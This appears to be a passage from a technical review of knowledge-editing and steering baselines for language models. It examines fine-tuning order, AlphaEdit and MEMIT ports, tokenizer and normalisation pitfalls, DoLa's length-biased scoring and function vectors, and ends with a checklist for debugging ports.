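FT-L and RoseLoRA both fail in either order, though judging by their capability scores, probably for opposite reasons. RoseLoRA leaves capability almost unchanged, so it probably changes the model too little. Yang and colleagues blame its tight limit on trainable weights. The experiment changed only the order, so we don't know whether a looser limit would make RoseLoRA work.

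FT-L severely damages the model's general abilities without inserting any of the new facts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on only the last token of the answer. If a name is five tokens long, for example, the model isn't trained to produce the first four.

That explanation works for zsRE, where most answers have several tokens, but it is less convincing for CounterFact. In *KLOD* (2026), Jeong, Kim and Kang found that only 40 of 3,000 sampled CounterFact answers had more than one token, so the last token was nearly always the whole answer. One possible cause is the end-of-text marker that Yang and colleagues appended to the answers for all methods. If FT-L then trained only on the last token, it would mainly have taught the model to stop. But FT-L also scored just 1.4 on CounterFact when Jeong and colleagues ran EasyEdit's own version on Llama-3, so if that version omits the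 marker, the marker can't be the whole explanation. FT-L's score of zero is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, and nobody has fully explained it.

### Larger batches and a better layer

With a batch size of 1, each update follows the gradient of a single fact, including the quirks of its wording. Averaging over many facts cancels much of that noise. When Yang and colleagues used larger batches in breadth-first training, FT-M's capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's. AdaLoRA gained less, probably because its low-rank update already limited the damage. Larger batches lowered generalisation a little for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA.

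Fine-tuning baselines had also copied their choice of layer from locate-then-edit methods, although a layer that suits ROME's formula may not suit gradient training. Yang and colleagues therefore tried every layer of the three models. In each layer, they tested five options for what to train: the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP block, or either of two matrices inside the MLP block. For Llama-3, this required 160 fine-tuning runs, each on 1,000 zsRE facts.

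Almost every location gave near-perfect reliability. Generalisation was best in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability was best preserved when training changed a single MLP matrix, especially in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritised capability and chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22 for Llama-3, the whole of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the second MLP matrix of layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. As a general rule, they recommend the second MLP matrix of a late layer. Only their Llama-3 choice follows this exactly, though they report that late layers also worked well in Qwen.

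### LocFT-BF against the specialised editors

LocFT-BF (localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline) combines breadth-first order, mini-batches and a chosen location. Yang and colleagues compared it with six specialised editors after 3,000 edits, using free generation. Its closest competitors included RLEdit, which trains a helper network to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes the changes without training. The third dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains real facts from Wikipedia. Each cell gives LocFT-BF's reliability, then the best competitor's.

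| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 99.0; RLEdit 66.7 | 98.9; UltraEdit 40.4 | 98.9; RLEdit 54.6 |
| CounterFact | 99.7; AlphaEdit 94.3 | 99.7; UltraEdit 57.6 | 99.7; MEMIT 68.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | 98.9; UltraEdit 72.7 | 98.9; RLEdit 60.8 | 99.4; UltraEdit 74.2 |

LocFT-BF's average lead was 33.72 percentage points, with a range of about 5 to 58.5. Capability stayed within about 3.5 points of the unedited model's in every case. At a much larger scale, with 100,000 zsRE facts and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LocFT-BF reached 99.8 on reliability and 57.6 on generalisation, while capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. RLEdit and UltraEdit, tested on smaller models, lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

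LocFT-BF does less well on generalisation. It led in six of the nine combinations, but on CounterFact with Qwen it scored 11.8 against MEMIT's 40.9. CounterFact's reworded prompts often place irrelevant text before the original sentence, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with similar random lead-ins. When Yang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF with such lead-ins too, its score rose to 44.9, higher than both MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's.

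LocFT-BF's scores also changed when Yang and colleagues, who invented the method, rebuilt their own implementation in LlamaFactory, a general fine-tuning library. Its generalisation score on CounterFact with Llama-3 rose from 33.2 to 71.5. They point to low-level differences, such as whether the code averages the loss over tokens or over examples.

They used the same library to test full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They conclude that it damages general abilities too much to be practical. This is true of Llama-3 and Mistral, but full fine-tuning looks much better on Qwen. On WikiBigEdit, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.5 on reliability, 96.2 on generalisation and 58.1 on capability, against 99.4, 53.3 and 59.8 for the original LocFT-BF. Full fine-tuning is the simplest baseline, and these results justify including it in comparisons on that model.

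### Whether the rivals had a comparable search

Yang and colleagues searched over every layer when tuning LocFT-BF, the method they propose. According to the paper's appendix, they did not do this for the rival methods. They tuned the rivals' batch sizes and added an end-of-text marker, but otherwise kept the official settings, including the layer. The unequal tuning favours LocFT-BF, because they had already shown that an inherited layer can worsen a method's results.

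The choice of settings probably matters for some of the rival methods. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Yang and colleagues tried two ways to carry over each method's choice of layers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the same layer numbers gave RLEdit a reliability of 8.9 and UltraEdit 12.5. Shifting the layers in proportion to the model's depth raised these scores to 30.5 and 34.2. LocFT-BF scored about 99 either way. AlphaEdit may also have had bad settings in Mistral and Qwen, where it scored only 3.3 and 2.7 on zsRE, compared with 64.5 in Llama-3.

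The search can't account for the whole lead, though. LocFT-BF had near-perfect reliability at nearly every location, so an unlucky choice would barely have lowered that score. The unequal search casts more doubt on the exact size of the gap and on the comparisons of capability and generalisation, where the choice of layer mattered. A fair rerun would search for the best layers for each editor under the same budget.

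### When the method may not revisit an edit

Breadth-first training needs all the facts at once, or at least a way to return to them. *Sequential editing* often means something stricter, where the editor changes the model as each request arrives and can't return to earlier requests. *HiEdit* (2026), for example, applies 8,000 edits with one fact per edit. Breadth-first fine-tuning on the same 8,000 facts together is an easier problem, even if both tables are headed "sequential editing". The 100,000 edits in the scaling test are sequential only in the looser sense.

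Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one. If each must take effect immediately, the operator can add it to the stored corrections and fine-tune again on all of them. If some delay is acceptable, the operator can collect corrections and retrain in small batches.

The reported timings allow a rough estimate of how long retraining would take. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit in Llama-3, so one run over 3,000 facts takes about 13 minutes. Retraining on the accumulated set after every request means processing 1 + 2 + … + 3,000 facts, or about 4.5 million, which would take two weeks. Retraining after every hundred requests takes about three and a half hours. AlphaEdit took 12.31 seconds per edit, or more than ten hours for the same 3,000 facts. Buffering requests is therefore practical at this scale, while retraining immediately after each one is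 slow. At 100,000 edits, immediate retraining would take over 40 years at the same speed.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) notes that keeping every past edit may be impractical or raise privacy problems. It also disputes that training must fail if past edits aren't revisited. Its sequential version trains on facts in groups of 100 and never returns to an earlier group. It stores summary statistics about the earlier groups and uses them to block weight changes that would disturb what the model learned from those groups. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, it reached a reliability of 71.1, while ordinary sequential fine-tuning reached 3.6.

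The old baseline lacked CrispEdit's protection, so CrispEdit's result does not justify it. The result does mean that depth-first order is a weakness of plain fine-tuning that other methods can overcome. Depth-first fine-tuning is a legitimate baseline for a strict one-at-a-time test, as long as the paper draws no conclusion about fine-tuning in general. Adding a breadth-first row, clearly marked as having access to all the facts, would show how much the one-at-a-time restriction lowers performance.

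### What other groups found

Jeong and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, provide a nearly controlled check. Their FT-M and LocFT-BF baselines trained the same kind of matrix in neighbouring layers of Llama-3 (21 and 22), with the same learning rate and number of epochs. FT-M trained depth-first with a batch size of 1, while LocFT-BF trained breadth-first with batches of 100. After 3,000 zsRE edits, FT-M scored 48.8 on reliability under teacher forcing and 30.1 on capability, while LocFT-BF scored 99.9 and 62.1.

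AlphaEdit scored 83.4 on reliability in the same test. It would therefore lead by about 35 points in a table with FT-M as the only fine-tuning baseline, but it trails LocFT-BF by about 17. Using FT-M instead of LocFT-BF thus inflates AlphaEdit's advantage over fine-tuning by 51 points, provided that the setting allows the baseline to see all the facts together.

Jeong and colleagues also measured *locality*, the percentage of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same after editing, which Yang and colleagues had replaced with a measure of capability. On CounterFact, LocFT-BF's locality was 1.9 in Llama-3 and 8.1 in Qwen, and other random seeds gave almost the same result in Llama-3. The rebuilt baseline therefore inserts nearly every fact but also changes nearly every neighbouring one. AlphaEdit's locality in Llama-3 was higher, at 15.8, but it too changed most unrelated answers.

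LocFT-BF's locality was better on zsRE, at 51.2. KLOD, the method Jeong and colleagues propose, is also fine-tuning, with extra terms that limit changes to the rest of the output distribution. It raised CounterFact locality in Llama-3 to 44.8 and kept reliability at 99.7, but generalisation fell somewhat. Fine-tuning can evidently still be improved as a baseline.

Studies disagree about how well LocFT-BF does when the model generates freely. All the scores below are for 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.

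| Study and test | LocFT-BF | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, free generation | 99.7 | 94.3 |
| Jeong and colleagues, exact match on 500 of the edits | 99.8 | 66.6 |
| Ikram and colleagues, with a question-answering instruction | 61.1 | 74.9 |
| Ikram and colleagues, question alone | 10.9 | 50.5 |

Jeong and colleagues used the official LocFT-BF code, while Ikram and colleagues followed the code and settings in EasyEdit for all their baselines. Ikram and colleagues' judge marked repeated text as wrong, and their example outputs show ordinary fine-tuning repeating a syllable until it ran out of space. A model might do this if its training answers lacked an end-of-text marker. That could explain part of LocFT-BF's low score, but this is a guess, and the prompts also differed. Ikram and colleagues were proposing a competing editor, which scored 79.4 with the instruction. LocFT-BF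 may already have become a baseline that scores lower than it should in someone else's comparison.

They did confirm LocFT-BF's main strength, which is preserving general skills. After the zsRE edits, the model scored 75.5 on school mathematics, compared with 73.5 before editing and 45.5 after AlphaEdit. They also found that LocFT-BF's reliability fell considerably at 10,000 edits, and attributed this to the limited capacity of a single layer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that Yang and colleagues report at 100,000 edits.

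Training order did not decide the result in every test. On zsRE, ordinary breadth-first fine-tuning over all the facts scored 46.8, and the sequential version scored 3.6. On CounterFact, the sequential version was slightly ahead, 19.1 to 12.3, but it halved the model's score on a broad knowledge test. Order matters a great deal, but breadth-first fine-tuning can still be a weak baseline if it uses a poor layer or lacks an end marker.

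### Which fine-tuning recent papers use

Only some papers have adopted the correction. KLOD and *CrispEdit* both include LocFT-BF alongside older forms of fine-tuning. *AnyEdit++* (2026) treats the fine-tuning editor FT-UKE as already strong and tries to improve it. But *MuEdit* (2026), from November, trains its fine-tuning baseline for "30 epochs per edit", which suggests the old depth-first loop. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* applies FT-L to each edit request with settings from EasyEdit. These papers are too few to show how common either practice is, but they show that the old baseline was still in use a year after the correction.

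Training on one fact at a time is sometimes right, as when a model receives only one edit and no later edit can overwrite it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted a single fact into a model, stopped when the loss fell below a threshold, and then tested whether further training erased it. Their fine-tuning baseline had a perfect success rate before the further training.

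The label FT-L in a table is a poor guide to what was run, because papers use it for different procedures. Yang and colleagues describe FT-L as training on the last answer token with a limit on weight changes. Jeong and colleagues ran it without the limit, using an EasyEdit option that computes the loss at the last position of the prompt. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) keeps the limit but maximises the likelihood of whole target sequences.

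*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) goes further and rebuilds FT-L as training confined to one layer, again without the limit. It tests six layers with three learning rates each, instead of reusing the settings of its own method. This version of FT-L beats the untuned model on all three of the paper's datasets, though ordinary fine-tuning of more layers does better. FT-L can therefore score zero in one paper and learn well in another, because the name covers different implementations.

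The first thing to check in a new or existing implementation of the baseline is the outermost loop of the training code. Training is depth-first if that loop runs over facts and breadth-first if it runs over epochs. The next things to check are which answer tokens are included in the loss, whether the answer ends with a stop marker, and how the layer was chosen. A breadth-first FT-M with mini-batches needs no special library and takes well under a second per edit, so it runs faster than most of the editors it would be compared with.

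## Moving a baseline to a new architecture

Fine-tuning is easy to move between models because standard training libraries support nearly all of them. Code for locate-then-edit and steering methods often contains assumptions that hold only for the models it was written for, so a low score on a new model may be due to a weakness in the method or an error in the port.

### The steps of a port

Porting starts with mapping the module names. A wrong name usually stops the program with an error, so this mistake seldom affects published results. Structural differences are riskier. For instance, Microsoft's Phi-3 merges several attention and MLP matrices that Llama keeps separate. The matrix that ROME and its successors edit is still separate, but any code that reads the merged ones must be rewritten.

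The next step is to choose the layers by copying the old layer numbers, scaling them to the new model's depth, or searching again. Scaling takes little compute and often works better than copying, as it did for RLEdit and UltraEdit in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but one has to search to find out whether the best layer lies in the scaled range.

The port must also use the right token. MEMIT, like ROME, works at the last token of the subject (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*). If the ported code reads a neighbouring token, the edit attaches the new fact to the wrong key.

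Padding is a common cause of such shifts. When a program processes several prompts together, it pads the shorter ones to equal length. Four padding tokens on the left move a subject from position 5 to position 9, and code that still reads position 5 gets a different word. In *Got bad results using MEMIT to edit Qwen model*, a support thread for the editing library EasyEdit, the maintainers said they had never tried the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and suggested padding on the right.

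Start markers, extra normalisation layers and precomputed statistics cause the failures that are hardest to notice. A rerun of the editor AlphaEdit on several new models had problems with start markers and extra normalisation layers, and AlphaEdit's formula shows how precomputed statistics can go wrong.

### How AlphaEdit protects old facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from MEMIT and restricted the directions in which an edit may change the matrix W. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of facts that should stay the same. If the change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for those keys do not change. Changes with this property lie in the *null space* of K₀.

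Suppose keys have three numbers, and the keys to protect are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The new fact has the key (1, 1, 1), and its output must shift by r. The smallest change that does this is r(1, 1, 1)/3, but it also shifts the output for (1, 2, 0) by r. The protected keys never use the third number, so AlphaEdit restricts the change to that direction and gets r(0, 0, 1). This shifts the output for the new key by r and leaves the outputs for both protected keys unchanged.

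For a batch of new facts with keys K₁, the full formula is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where R is the gap between the target outputs and the current ones, P is the projection, I is the identity matrix, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT's version for sequential editing has no P and puts K₀K₀ᵀ inside the brackets. It therefore balances old facts against new ones, whereas AlphaEdit excludes changes that would disturb the old ones.

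In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate and depends on the facts sampled.

Anyone porting AlphaEdit has to recalculate P from the new model's keys. A matrix left over from another model may load without an error. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, both have MLP blocks with an inner width of 14,336, so a matrix computed for one would load into the other. The eigenvalue cut-off below which directions count as unused also needs checking, because eigenvalues grow with the square of the activations. If a new model's keys are ten times larger, its eigenvalues are a hundred times larger, and fewer directions fall below the cut-off. If the keys are smaller, the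 code treats directions that matter as unused.

### MEMIT's uneven scores

The baselines in the AlphaEdit paper show why ports matter for reported gains. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, efficacy in GPT-J was 99.8 with AlphaEdit and 98.6 with MEMIT. In Llama-3-8B, it was 98.9 with AlphaEdit but only 65.7 with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's reported gain is about 1 point on GPT-J, which MEMIT's inventors wrote their code for, and 33 points on the newer Llama-3-8B.

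The two methods share most of their code, so a wrong module or token position would have harmed both. MEMIT could still have had an unsuitable setting for Llama-3, such as the weight it gives to old facts. It is also possible that unrestricted changes simply do more damage in that model. The scores alone cannot decide between these explanations. (ROME's 57.5 on GPT-J is also suspiciously low, and its mismatched keys may explain part of that.)

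Baghel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B. When MEMIT inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts at once, the new answer became the top prediction for 91.7% of them. A second pass over the same facts reduced this to 14.3% and ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. In GPT-J, the rate was 99.3% after the second pass. PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, reached 95.3% after two passes in Llama-2, so the basic port was probably sound. Baghel and colleagues suspect that a combination of Llama's training and MEMIT's less precise weight changes caused the collapse. They used EasyEdit's default settings, so poor tuning could also have caused it.

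### Rerunning AlphaEdit on eight models

In June 2026, Ananth Suresh and Arya Hariharan published *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They inserted 2,000 facts in batches of 100 using the official code, which they say they changed only to resolve software dependencies. On the three models from the original paper's main results, AlphaEdit's efficacy was within 0.4 points of the published values on CounterFact and within 1.8 points on zsRE. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 99.3 on CounterFact, compared with the published 98.9.

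Suresh and Hariharan then studied five newer models. The official code had no settings for these models, so they placed the edits at about 15% to 30% of each model's depth and adjusted the module names. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after editing.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 → 91.7 | 85.1 → 60.0 | 29.9 → 88.0 |
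| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 87.1 → 66.5 | 32.7 → 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 86.1 → 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 54.5 → 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |

AlphaEdit's edits probably broke Gemma-2. The edited model scored near 50 on CounterFact's efficacy, generalisation and specificity metrics. A model that produces noise would score about the same, because CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers. Gemma-2's efficacy of 45.3 therefore doesn't show that AlphaEdit inserted nearly half the facts. The model also scored almost nothing on zsRE, which is stricter.

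AlphaEdit's almost perfect editing of Qwen2.5-3B also strengthens the suspicion that it had bad settings in the LocFT-BF comparison, where it failed almost completely on zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B. That comparison used more edits and free generation, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a method that works so well on the 3B model should not fail so badly on the 7B model.

In Suresh and Hariharan's study, the port of AlphaEdit failed on two of the five new models. They conclude that AlphaEdit's advantage does not carry over to every architecture, but their results don't show this because they ran no other editing method on any model. The study confirms AlphaEdit's own scores on the original models, but not its lead over MEMIT or ROME. On Gemma-2, MEMIT might have failed just as badly, in which case AlphaEdit would have lost no advantage.

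### A start token in the wrong place

Gemma-2 first scored close to zero on both datasets, partly because of the scoring code. Gemma-2's tokenizer puts a start marker in front of every string. This is useful at the beginning of a prompt, but the scoring code also tokenised each answer separately, so the answer "Paris" became two tokens, the marker and "Paris". The code then looked up the probability of the marker instead of the probability of "Paris". The extra token also made the code read the model's predictions one position off.

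After Suresh and Hariharan removed the start marker, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.0001. The table contains the corrected results. The editing code also tokenises answers, so a port needs the same check there. Otherwise, the search for the target vector could train the model to produce the start marker instead of the new fact.

The scoring for Gemma-2 may still be partly wrong. Before any edit, Gemma-2 scored 10.9 on zsRE, while the smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.9. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but it is large enough to justify reading Gemma-2's answers.

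The problem is clearer for Phi-3, which had a CounterFact efficacy of 46.4 before editing, while every other unedited model in the study scored below 25. Efficacy should be low before editing because the model has not yet learned the false facts. A score near 50 suggests that the test could not detect the facts Phi-3 had learned. Given the sentence "The capital of France is", the model apparently assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, yet it wrote fluent and factually coherent text when generating freely.

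Suresh and Hariharan checked for start markers and position errors and found none, but their diagnostics show another possible cause. The tokenizer split "Paris" into two tokens, 29871 and 3681. In the Llama 2 vocabulary, on which Phi-3's is based, token 29871 is a bare space. Phi-3 would normally continue the sentence with a single token for "Paris" that already includes the space. If the scoring code treats the bare space as the start of the answer, every answer gets a tiny probability, including the correct one. This would not fully explain why Berlin came out ahead, and Suresh and Hariharan did not test it.

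The study suggests that Phi-3's merged matrices may cause the method to misidentify where facts are stored, or that an instruction-trained model may respond poorly to bare factual prompts. Merged matrices can't explain a bad score before editing, because no edit has used them yet. Until the unedited model passes a simple test of known facts, Phi-3's result is not evidence against AlphaEdit.

### The extra normalisation layer in Gemma-2

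Gemma-2 differs from the original models in a way that does affect the mathematics, because it normalises the output of the MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. GPT-J and Llama-3 add the output directly, so an edit that changes the output by d changes the stream by d. Gemma-2's RMSNorm layer first divides the output vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry), then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which is ignored here.

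Suppose the MLP block produces (3, 4). The root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, and the normalised output is (0.85, 1.13). If an edit to the weights doubles the block's output to (6, 8), the root mean square also doubles and the normalised output is still (0.85, 1.13), so the rest of the model receives the same vector as before.

Edits that change the direction do reach the stream, but the normalisation distorts them. Adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which normalises to (1.26, 0.63). The stream's first number rises by about 0.42 instead of 5, and its second falls by 0.50 although the edit added nothing to it. AlphaEdit inherits MEMIT's assumption that the stream changes by the amount added, so its edits miss their target in Gemma-2.

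When the projection fully protects a key, the MLP output for that key stays the same, so its normalised version does too. Suresh and Hariharan's argument that the normalisation may also undermine the protection of old facts therefore doesn't apply to such keys. The extra normalisation layer explains why new facts fail to appear, but not by itself why specificity dropped from 86.1 to 55.2. An unsuitable eigenvalue cut-off or a faulty projection matrix could have caused the drop.

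A better port might solve part of the problem. Baghel and colleagues explain that MEMIT searches for the ideal output of a whole layer, while ROME searches for the ideal output of the MLP block. In Gemma-2, one could run the search on the block's output before normalisation. The search would then account for the rescaling, because it tests each candidate by running the rest of the model. But normalisation limits the length of the vector the block can add to the residual stream, so some edits may remain impossible. Baghel and colleagues leave such adaptations to future work.

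### Garbled text and an odd result at 5,000 edits

In the rerun, AlphaEdit's probability-based scores matched those Fang and colleagues reported, but its scores based on generated text did not. One of these, *consistency*, compares the model's text about an edited subject with reference text. For edited Llama-3-8B, it was 32.4 in the original paper and 3.4 in the rerun. The unedited model's score was also much lower in the rerun, at 3.6 compared with 24.1, so editing can't be the only cause of the gap.

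Suresh and Hariharan traced at least part of the problem to the code's own text-generation function. It processes several prompts together and at first reads only as many tokens from each as the shortest one contains. For longer prompts, the stored attention data can become misaligned, making the text incoherent. When they switched to the standard Hugging Face function and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited models' results came closer to the published values. The edited models still wrote poorly, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the cause was another fault or the editing itself.

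Some evidence suggests that editing need not destroy text generation. In the LocFT-BF and CrispEdit comparisons, Llama-3 edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer in free generation for most CounterFact facts. A change in a supporting library might explain why the original experiments produced normal text. Such changes have affected other work. For example, a large test of steering methods left two model families out of one experiment because Hugging Face had changed how its software handles caching and tokenization.

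Suresh and Hariharan also extended the editing to 10,000 facts. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy in all four models tested was again at chance, between 48 and 50. They interpret this as a limit of the null-space protection. But Llama-3-8B still scored 0.86 on a sentiment test after 5,000 edits, almost the same as after 4,000, and GPT-J's CounterFact efficacy returned to 97.8 after 10,000. Neither result would be expected if the edits had broken the models. Unless these tests came from separate runs, a fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation is more likely than a collapse followed by a recovery. The slow decline of Llama-3-8B on general tests is better evidence of a limit. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.52 after 5,000 edits to 0.11 after 10,000.

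### DoLa: a gain that came partly from answer length

Steering methods need less model-specific code than editors, but they also rely on assumptions about what happens inside a model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on many models that the methods' inventors had not tried.

DoLa is designed to make answers more factual by comparing layers. It converts the vector at each of several candidate layers into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and selects the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by log(q_final/q_early), which favours tokens whose probability has risen. If one token goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and another from 0.3 to 0.5, the first scores higher because its probability quadrupled. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters gradually in the later layers.

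The DoLa paper reports results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama's MC2 score from 0.41 to 0.64. MC2 is the share of the offered answers' total probability that goes to the true ones.

Da Silva and colleagues found a mistake in this calculation. The code scores an answer by adding up its tokens' scores. Log-probabilities are never positive, so with them an extra token can never raise the total. DoLa's raw scores were positive, and the code did not convert them back into probabilities, so each extra token raised the total. An answer of twelve tokens at 0.5 each would beat one of five tokens at 0.8 each, by 6 to 4, because it is longer. With proper normalisation, DoLa's MC2 on Llama-7B was 0.52, and its gain over the plain model shrank from 0.23 to 0.11.

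They confirmed the explanation by giving the plain model the same flaw, without DoLa. They made its raw scores positive, added a constant of 20 and skipped the normalisation. The table shows MC2 for six of the ten models.

| Model | Plain model | DoLa, normalised | DoLa, not normalised | Plain model with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
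| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

In this case, the error raised the new method's score instead of lowering the baseline's. It can also mislead later researchers who use DoLa as a baseline. If they copy the published 0.64, their baseline score will be too high. Researchers who instead score DoLa correctly on Llama 2 will get almost no gain and may wrongly suspect a mistake in their port.

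Apart from the first Llama, only Pythia clearly benefited on TruthfulQA. On FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the factual continuation of a news text, DoLa raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 58% to 63%, lowered Pythia's from 51% to 48%, and changed the other models by about a point at most. Insufficient tuning is an unlikely explanation. Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of layers and six values of DoLa's other setting, then reported the best combination for each model, a procedure that favours DoLa. (Their two tables for Qwen 2 7B disagree, one showing a loss in MC2 and the other a small gain, so small differences deserve little weight.)

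They also found that, in the models whose layer-by-layer probabilities they plotted, true and false answers both had low probabilities in most layers and then rose at the same layer. Probabilities from an early layer are therefore little help in telling which answer is true. This is good evidence that DoLa's assumption fails in these models and that its poor results there are genuine.

### Function vectors and task vectors

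The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then names a new country, a model will usually give its capital. Both methods record what happens inside the model as it processes such a prompt, then reuse it on prompts without examples.

A *function vector* is built from the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. The method averages each head's output over many prompts, each containing ten examples, then sums the averages for the heads that contribute most to the right answer. It adds this sum to the residual stream at one layer. A *task vector* is simpler: it is the whole residual stream vector at one layer, copied from a prompt with five examples. It replaces the vector at the same layer in a prompt without examples.

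Da Silva and colleagues tested the two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The eleven tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations. For each model and task, they compared accuracy under steering with accuracy from five ordinary examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

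| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. Tuning the function vectors also involved trying eight numbers of heads and eight strengths. This tuning raised the share that reached 90% from 20% to 52%, so a paper that ports function vectors with the default settings will often use a much weaker baseline than it could have.

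The number of attention heads needed to build a function vector can differ greatly between models. In GPT-J, on which function vectors were first developed, two of the 448 heads are almost enough for the capitals task. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector has no effect on the same task until it includes 128 heads, and it keeps improving up to 512. A port that kept the number of heads used for GPT-J would therefore score near zero on Mistral, even if its code had no errors.

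Even after tuning, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half of the five-example accuracy. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers picked the best result from hundreds of settings or more on only 50 test items. They found no clear link between the results and architectural features such as the number of layers or the type of attention. A reader therefore can't predict from a model's specifications whether a function vector will work, so the port needs a direct test.

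### Does the model or the dataset matter more?

An earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), seems to suggest the opposite. It tested vectors made from the average difference between contrasting prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 datasets, each about one behaviour or personality trait. For each dataset, it measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grew as the steering strength increased.

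Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 when the test prompts resembled those used to make the steering vector, and 0.59 when the instructions changed. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. For several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction.

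The two studies are compatible. Tan and colleagues compared only two models, and they chose the best layer for each by testing every layer, so neither model used a layer copied from the other. A rank correlation also ignores the overall strength of steering, so it would be perfect even if every dataset steered half as strongly in Qwen as in Llama. Da Silva and colleagues tested many more models but used different methods and tasks. The studies suggest that a steering baseline can fail because of the model or because of the dataset, and a failure on one dataset can't show which.

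*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a follow-up master's thesis posted online in February 2026, examined 36 of these datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found signs that help to identify unsuitable ones. Steering was more reliable when the differences between contrasting prompts pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. Braun used only one model, so the thesis does not show whether these signs predict success elsewhere. But checking them before any steering takes little compute, and would give researchers porting a baseline an early warning that steering may be unreliable.

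### Separating a bad port from a method that does not transfer

The aim is to test each part of the port separately, starting with those that involve no editing or steering.

1. **Run the original model with the current software.** If its old result no longer appears, a library update may be responsible, and the new model has to wait.

2. **Score the new model before changing it.** It should prefer "Paris" to "Berlin" as the capital of France. Print the tokens of a few answers and look for start markers and separate spaces. Phi-3 would have failed this test.

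3. **Check the position and the statistics.** Print the token at the position the code reads, both for a single prompt and for a padded batch. Recalculate any stored matrix from the new model, and count how many directions the cut-off leaves free.

4. **Insert the target vector without editing the weights.** Put the vector found by the editor's search into the running model. If the answer does not change, suspect the layer, the position or the search. If it does change but the weight edit fails, suspect the step that turns the vector into new weights.

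5. **Measure the change in the residual stream after one edit.** It should match the intended change. In Gemma-2, this test would expose the rescaling immediately. The output for a protected key should stay almost the same.

6. **Search the settings on separate validation data.** Include the layer, the strength and anything else that depends on the model's size, such as the number of heads.

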